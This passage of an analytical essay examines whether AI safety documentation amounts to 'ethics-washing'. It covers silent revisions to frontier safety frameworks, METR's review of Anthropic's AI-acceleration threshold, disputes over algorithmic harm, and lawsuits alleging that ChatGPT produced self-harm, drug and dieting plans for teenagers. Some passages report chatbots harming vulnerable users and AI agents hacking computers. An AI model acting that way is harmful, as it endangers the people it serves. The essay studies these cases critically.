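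Tests can also become too easy. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure their full ability. Anthropic then had to rely more on judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

### Whether findings change a release

Critics also complain that companies release their models whatever the tests show. In at least one clear case, a finding changed how a company released its model, though it did not stop the release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains.

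California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives a specific promise some legal force, but only until the developer rewrites it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Under the current policy, Anthropic's own executives decide whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

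### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

A promise is worth less if a company can weaken it without readers noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and everything those developers had published about their revisions, such as lists of changes and blog posts. The method had three steps:

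1. Match each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one.
2. Record whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and note any new commitments.
3. Check whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about each material change.

Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. The next version of the threshold referred only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, although it had removed the only number from this one.

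The table covers the eight revisions Zhu examined for which the developer had published an account. "Partly announced" means the developer mentioned the kind of commitment but not what had happened to it.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
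| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Developers left 30% of the changes out of their accounts entirely. The figure rises to 64% if partly announced changes also count as undisclosed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for the company.

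Of the existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Developers failed to fully announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall, because the 75% excludes 173 new commitments, and new and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the weakened ones.

The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Claude models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. In one check, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's codes 94% of the time on whether a developer's account pointed to a change, but only 76% when they also had to separate full from partial announcements. Zhu also had no figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually secretive.

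If a list of changes omits one, that does not prove deceit either, since the people who wrote it may have described the main themes and overlooked the details. Anyone can compare two published versions, as Zhu did, but few readers will compare dozens of commitments line by line.

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for an explanation of how and why the framework changed, which a company can give in general terms. A marked-up copy would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

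### Anthropic's August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much can depend on a few words. Under the company's policy, a special threshold applies if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two requirements:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
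2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to more computing power or other resources.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

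On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had therefore made the threshold look further away than it did to Anthropic's own staff.

The same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was uncertain enough that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers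 could not check much of the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could teach other companies to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but the first mainly protects Anthropic's business, while the second would justify secrecy on safety grounds. Without seeing the evidence, an outsider cannot tell which reason applies to a particular redaction.

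Anthropic's public position changed within days. It had warned in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

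The timing doesn't prove that METR's criticism caused the announcement, since Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. Still, the episode doesn't fit the simplest version of ethics-washing. Anthropic gave a potential critic access to its private estimates, METR published an unwelcome finding, and the company then conceded the main point. But Anthropic kept control of the evidence and could refuse individual requests from METR. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight. The company can narrow the arrangement whenever it likes, so it is a weak guarantee of oversight, even if it worked fairly well this time.

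### Replies to the critics

One reply to the charge is that companies publish things that embarrass them. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. It also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose.

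Such admissions make it less likely that system cards are purely reputation management, since a company that cared only about its image would have kept quiet about the classifier. But Mowshowitz's praise depends on the assumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst problems. A calculating company might also admit small faults to make the rest of a document more believable.

A better reply is that specific commitments give critics a standard to judge a company by. Cotra needed Anthropic's published definition of its threshold to argue that the company had crossed it. The Midas Project relied on OpenAI's framework when it accused the company of releasing a model without the promised safeguards. Zhu could count weakened commitments because developers had written them down. A company that wanted only to look responsible would do better to publish vague principles, and many frameworks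 do contain vague promises alongside the specific ones.

### Critics who fear a catastrophe

Ethics-washing began as an accusation by people worried about discrimination, surveillance and weak regulation. In November 2026, people who fear an AI catastrophe made a similar accusation against Anthropic. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself.

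Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the Center's three main charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, also co-wrote the safetywashing paper.

The signatories disagree about many things. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI catastrophe for many years, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. Thomas Metzinger, who had accused the European Commission's expert group of ethics-washing in 2019, also signed. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence.

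The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", which Zhu's results support only in part. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, so it did not make that change quietly. But it did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes in the same revision. For example, it did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

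Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center", a general defence that did not answer the particular charges. The usual argument for loosening commitments is that a developer that holds back alone will fall behind its competitors and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, giving companies a reason to loosen them further.

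Khlaaf and Hendrycks would want different things from a system card. Khlaaf thinks Anthropic pays too much attention to catastrophe, and would not be satisfied by an excellent section on biological weapons. An excellent section on bias would not satisfy Hendrycks, who thinks Anthropic's conduct makes a catastrophe more likely. They agree that a reputation for safety does not make up for unsafe conduct.

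### Which practices meet the conditions

One system card can contain both a test that has consequences and a test that has none, so calling the whole card ethics-washing makes little sense. The table applies the condition about binding decisions to individual practices.

| Practice | Does it bind the developer? | Is it ethics-washing? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold that triggers stated safeguards | Yes, if the developer keeps to it | No |
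| Promising only that the company "may consider" a step such as a pause | No | Yes, if the company advertises this as a safeguard |
| Weakening a commitment without announcing it | The old commitment no longer does | Yes, if the company still takes credit for it |
| Reporting bias results with no score that would delay a release | Apparently not | Yes, if the company uses the results to advertise its fairness |
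| Describing a speed-up of just under two as "not yet" two | The threshold still applied, and Anthropic later acknowledged meeting it | Probably not, but it was misleading |
| Letting METR publish critical conclusions with the evidence redacted | Only through publicity | No, though the public has to trust METR |

The charge of ethics-washing applies more naturally to the bias results than to the weapons tests, which is perhaps surprising given how much of the criticism concerns catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to dangerous capabilities but not to unfair treatment. The company may have unpublished internal rules about bias. If it doesn't, it could report a bad score on a stereotype test in the system card without changing anything in response.

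The most important missing evidence is about companies' internal decisions, such as which releases they delayed or altered because of a test and which results they left out of the card. Court cases and auditors with enough access may reveal some of this. Outsiders can also now watch what Anthropic does differently after meeting its research threshold.

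## Whether people harmed by AI lost a way to hold companies to account

A rejected job applicant can do very little with a 300-page system card. There are three possible explanations for this:

1. **Displacement.** People could once use AI documents and audits to hold companies to account, and assurance for experts has replaced this.
2. **Absence.** The documents never gave them that power.
3. **Other channels.** People hold companies to account through courts, regulators, the press and protest, with or without the documents.

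If harmed people lost a way to hold companies to account when developers turned to catastrophic risk, there should be early cases in which people used a model card or an audit to get a remedy, and fewer such cases since. The other two possibilities involve no loss, and both can be true: documentation and audits may never have given harmed people a way to hold companies to account, and people may do so through other channels.

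### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues collected cases that are useful for checking this. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", found 296 results, and added cases from two earlier academic collections and the news. Removing poor matches and duplicates left 87 candidates. From these, they kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, and stopped at 43, when new cases no longer added anything to their analysis.

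By a count of their case table, public interest groups took part in 31 of the disputes and affected individuals in 26. Individuals acted alone in only two. A Canadian tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt compensation after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about a fare. Shannon Carpenter accused McDonald's of collecting customers' voiceprints at a drive-through without consent, and the case ended without any apparent remedy.

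No model card or system card appears in the descriptions of the 43 cases. This is only weak evidence that cards are useless, because the descriptions are short and many of the systems probably never had a card. But several people got redress, apparently without a card.

Audits mattered in at least two of the disputes. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, and wrongly told parents to repay childcare benefits. A 2019 audit confirmed the discrimination. A parliamentary inquiry followed, the cabinet resigned in 2021, and the government has been compensating families since. Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid services before using it. After legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, the state delayed the change, and fewer people lost coverage than initially projected.

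Both algorithms belonged to governments, and both audits led to action because a parliament or an agency had the power to respond to the findings. In a third case, over cuts to home care in Arkansas, the state granted back pay but resisted an audit of the algorithm.

There is also no obvious sign that people harmed by AI lost more often after 2022. British students overturned their algorithmic grades in 2020, Moffatt won in 2024, and in 2025 authors obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion from Anthropic over pirated books. This is only a rough check, because Pi and colleagues did not choose their cases to measure a trend. In the two disputes closest to catastrophic risk, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a 2025 hunger strike against Anthropic, the campaigners got none of what they demanded.

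### How institutions responded

Pi and colleagues sorted the responses of companies and public bodies into six strategies.

| Strategy | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions | The tribunal ordered the airline to pay |
| Denying or playing down the harm | Cruise left out of its first report to regulators that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian | California suspended its permit, and Cruise settled with the victim for $8–12 million |
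| Restricting ways to complain | Arkansas argued that people had to finish its internal appeals before going to court | The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument |
| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the British grading system "robust" | The government abandoned the grades within days |
| Withholding information | Houston's school district treated a formula for rating teachers as a trade secret | It agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not challenge |
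| Making small concessions or delaying | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse workers while it appealed a €32 million fine | The dispute continues |

Most of these defences eventually failed, but even a bad defence takes up the other side's time and money. In the Idaho case over disability support, the state claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they never had a fair chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new formula. In March 2025 a court found the state in contempt for its delays, and the work was still incomplete in 2026, fourteen years after the lawsuit began.

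Five factors influenced the outcomes: how easily people could trace the harm to someone, how much support and publicity they had, how much the institution stood to lose by changing, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the complainants framed the problem. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. The writers who sued Anthropic could rely on a court to enforce American copyright law. European regulators fined the face recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe.

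Systems were easier to change than individual outcomes. The case table records the withdrawal of a system or feature in 16 disputes and compensation or restored benefits in seven, although one of the seven, against McDonald's over unpaid wages, is described as still in progress.

In an unresolved case that closely resembles that of the rejected 54-year-old, job seekers accuse Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers, of discriminating by age, race and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and employers made the decisions. In 2024 a judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court let other applicants across the country join the claim under federal age discrimination law, which is much older than model cards. If the applicants win, people will be able to hold a software supplier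 to account even if it publishes nothing.

Pi and colleagues could include only disputes that became public, which is a major limitation of their study. Someone who never learns that software rejected her will not start a dispute, so the researchers cannot estimate how many harmed people get a remedy.

### The families' suits against OpenAI

A system card has helped at least one family make its case in court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they use OpenAI's own test results from the card to argue that the company had tested the model poorly.

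The results come from the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI had published less than three weeks earlier. Adam had used an older model, GPT-4o. The Raines infer from the card that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that it handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly in those tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced tests with several rounds of conversation. When it gave GPT-4o the same tests, the score fell to 73.5%. The Raines argue that OpenAI built a product for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with isolated questions.

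The parents of a teenager who died by suicide also cite OpenAI's safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risk. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before an event at Google, and that employees were dismayed to see the framework treated as an afterthought. Their son's death is not a catastrophe as the framework defines it, but they could still use OpenAI's promises to argue that the company had been careless.

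Adam's parents used OpenAI's card as evidence in their complaint, which is good evidence that a document for experts can help people who have been harmed. OpenAI can't easily dispute the figures because it published them. However, the card appeared almost four months after Adam's death, so it could not have warned his parents. It was also a small part of their evidence. They learned of ChatGPT's role by searching his devices, and most of the complaint describes his conversations and the design of the product. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

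The family's *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. These claims rest on general liability rules that existed long before AI documentation. A failure-to-warn claim concerns what ordinary users could have known, and a company can hardly answer it by pointing to a technical report that few parents would read.

Other families have since sued. Kristie Carrier filed a lawsuit in June 2026 that blames the design of GPT-4o for Alice Carrier's death (*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). Her lawyers counted at least 18 related death and injury cases in California's state courts, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

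If plaintiffs often quote system cards, companies will have a reason to publish fewer revealing comparisons. A law requiring companies to publish specific test results would help, because a cautious lawyer could not remove them. California's SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but not the results of tests on self-harm.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

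The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies heavily on OpenAI's advertising, such as posts assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, to argue that the company misled the public. Advertising suits a claim about deceiving consumers because far more of them see an advertisement than a system card. The state also cites OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, but for the narrower purpose of showing that the non-profit that sets these rules belongs in a Florida court along with the company that sells ChatGPT.

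The state's evidence of danger comes from news reports, the Raine complaint and tests by outsiders. In one test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning, then produced detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI did not choose the questions or limit what the researchers could publish. The test is much closer to Buolamwini and Gebru's audit than to the confidential assessments that companies commission, and it gave a state official evidence for a lawsuit.

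Eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and had harmful conversations with vulnerable users (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The suits rest on state consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*).

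As that headline suggests, the states complain about AI agents that break into computers as well as about harm to children. The same officials are pursuing both in the same lawsuits, which is evidence that concern about dangerous capabilities has not replaced concern for ordinary users.

A state's victory might not compensate anyone. Florida wants the court, among other things, to order OpenAI to obey the state's consumer law and stop collecting children's data without notice, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC. The families' suits are a more direct way to get damages. Both kinds of suit work best for people who used a chatbot, because their conversations leave a record. The rejected applicant has no such record and may not know whom to sue.

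### Rights to notice, explanation and appeal

The applicant would benefit more from a right to be told about the software and to challenge its result. Governments promised several such rights, then delayed, replaced or withdrew them. The table separates rights that people already had from those that had not yet taken effect.

| Where | What affected people were due | What happened | Did they lose a protection already in force? |
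|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An explanation of AI's role in certain high-risk decisions, such as hiring | The EU postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 | No, but they must wait longer |
| Colorado | Notice, correction and human review of important decisions | In May 2026 the state replaced its AI Act before the Act took effect; the new law keeps all three and starts in January 2027 | No |
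| US federal agencies | Notice that an agency had used AI, and a chance to opt out | A 2024 memorandum introduced both; its replacement dropped them in April 2025 | Yes |

Gaikwad and colleagues describe these changes without attributing any of them to concern about catastrophic risk, and other causes are more likely. The European Commission proposed its delay largely because technical standards were late and businesses wanted more time. Colorado's original law faced years of complaints about its cost to companies. The April 2025 memorandum came from a new administration that wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster.

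The federal change is the clearest loss, but it removed a protection against government agencies and left people's rights against companies unchanged. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so the applicant could ask for a human review but could not sue under that law if the employer refused. Europeans also keep older rights under data protection law, including a right to contest some decisions made entirely by computer.

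The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while its rules on hiring software were delayed. A defender of the displacement theory could argue that officials put their effort into the most powerful models and neglected the rest. A simpler explanation is that few companies build such models, whereas rules on hiring software affect employers everywhere and therefore attract more opposition. Laws on catastrophic risk may survive partly because they cost most businesses little. Delaying both sets of rules would not have helped the job applicant.

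### North Carolina's visible systems

The public can also find out that a government uses AI long before anyone can challenge that use. To study this, Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it published a plan for AI in July 2026. They also examined 49 documents from 19 states. An AI model helped sort the text, and people judged what was legally binding.

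By September 2026, North Carolina's agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and set up oversight teams. They also had to notify people whom AI might affect, though nobody could enforce this duty. The plan recommended but did not require a way for the public to give feedback by December 2026, disclosure to benefits applicants by March 2027, and staff to handle concerns by the end of 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues call this pattern "visibility-first governance".

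Someone denied public assistance could still appeal through the ordinary process, which includes hearings and judicial review, but might not know that AI had contributed to the decision.

The reasons were mostly practical. The governor could order agencies to list their systems, but new rights to sue or complain required the legislature. Agencies also had limited staff for handling complaints. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Two bills, one on everyday harm and one on dangerous AI, had been stuck in committee since 2025. The first would let victims of deepfakes sue, and the second would make developers report AI safety incidents within 72 hours.

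The state has passed one strong remedy. Making or sharing AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children is a felony, and people depicted in private images altered with AI can sue. Such a law is easier to write when there is a deliberate offender and an obvious victim. A mistaken benefits decision may involve neither, even if it leaves someone without money for food.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which a public list of systems reassures people before they have any new rights. They have not shown that this is happening, but suggest watching whether officials meet the plan's deadlines or start citing the plan as a reason to do nothing more. They studied only North Carolina and did not interview residents. Their findings fit the absence explanation better than the displacement one, since the state has not yet created an AI-specific right that people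 could have lost.

### Audits by the people affected

Affected people could also conduct audits themselves. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer participants at a 2025 AI conference examined four kinds of system in a 90-minute workshop: a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers, a chatbot funded by advertising, software that removes sexual images, and the work of people who label hateful posts.

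Four groups each had half an hour to record harms on a worksheet. They considered what the system produced, how it led people to behave, whom it connected or separated, and the terms on which people used it. They then traced each harm to a stage of development.

All four groups found problems in the data and in how developers had defined the task. The group examining image removal asked who had decided what counted as "sexually explicit". A conventional audit might accept the developer's definition and count how often the software applied it correctly. If that definition includes drag performances, the software could remove images of them and still score perfectly. Participants also recognised, as an outsider might not, that a flawed therapy chatbot may be better than nothing for a teenager who cannot safely talk to anyone nearby.

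This has shown only that such a workshop is possible. The four systems were hypothetical, so no company had to answer the participants or change anything. The participants had technical backgrounds in AI. Every group found fault with the definition of the problem, perhaps because the worksheet asked about it. Pranav and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and did not compare the results with those of an ordinary audit. A better test would have applicants rejected by a real company and professional auditors both examine its hiring software, and would record what each group found and what the company fixed.

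### Reporting flaws from outside

People can also report faults, though they may not be believed at first, as one of Pi and colleagues' cases shows. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its telephone helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. Activists and experts soon found that it gave weight-loss tips to people seeking help with eating disorders. A vice president of the charity accused one user of making this up. After others confirmed the problem, the charity suspended the chatbot in June.

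This worked quickly because anyone could repeat the test, the advice was obviously harmful, and the charity could simply switch the chatbot off. A biased hiring program is harder to report because one rejection proves little and an applicant cannot see how the program treated everyone else. She would need a channel that combined her report with those of other applicants.

Public collections of incident reports can help people harmed by AI hold companies to account. The AI Incident Database gave Pi and colleagues many of their candidate cases, and they recommend more reporting platforms, complaint templates and shared tools. So far the database has mainly proved useful to researchers, and it cannot make an employer reconsider a decision. California's incident system has a similar weakness, because officials don't have to review reports from the public.

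Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that a government running such a channel should state who can submit a concern, which office receives it, what that office can do and when it must reply. North Carolina's feedback system would be a good place to try this. A company could adopt the same rules by adding an address and a deadline to its system card, but affected people would need a regulator or a contract to enforce the rules.

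### Causal Cards

A company accused of discrimination may admit that two groups get different results but offer an innocent explanation. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document called a Causal Card to record how well the evidence supports such an explanation.

Suppose the supermarket has to explain why its program recommends older applicants half as often as younger ones. It says the program selects for recent computer training, not age. This claim about causes could be wrong. For example, the supermarket may lack data on something important, such as whether earlier employers offered training to older staff. Even if the claim is right, people can disagree about whether recent training is a fair requirement for stacking shelves.

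A Causal Card would require the supermarket to record its assumptions, what it left out, whether other reasonable models gave the same answer, and what it would do as a result. Zanna and colleagues also want companies to be able to report that the evidence is inconclusive, and want them to match the strength of their claims and actions to that of the evidence.

They demonstrated the idea on UCI Adult, a public dataset about people's incomes that researchers often use to study fairness. They applied three methods for inferring causes to the data. Their results differed on some of the possible routes to unequal incomes, so a route could appear in one result and be missing or unresolved in another. An analyst who used only one method might therefore have confidently reported a conclusion that another method would not support.

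This demonstration used old data and did not test a working system. Nobody has yet shown that a Causal Card helps an affected person, but a lawyer might use one in court. If the supermarket claimed that age played no part, the lawyer could point to the card and ask why another reasonable model found that it did.

A company could also abuse the card by calling every uncomfortable result uncertain. Zanna and colleagues reject this use and write that action need not wait for certainty. But the card would not compel the supermarket to act. The applicant would still need a law requiring the company to justify the gap, and a way to find out that the card existed.
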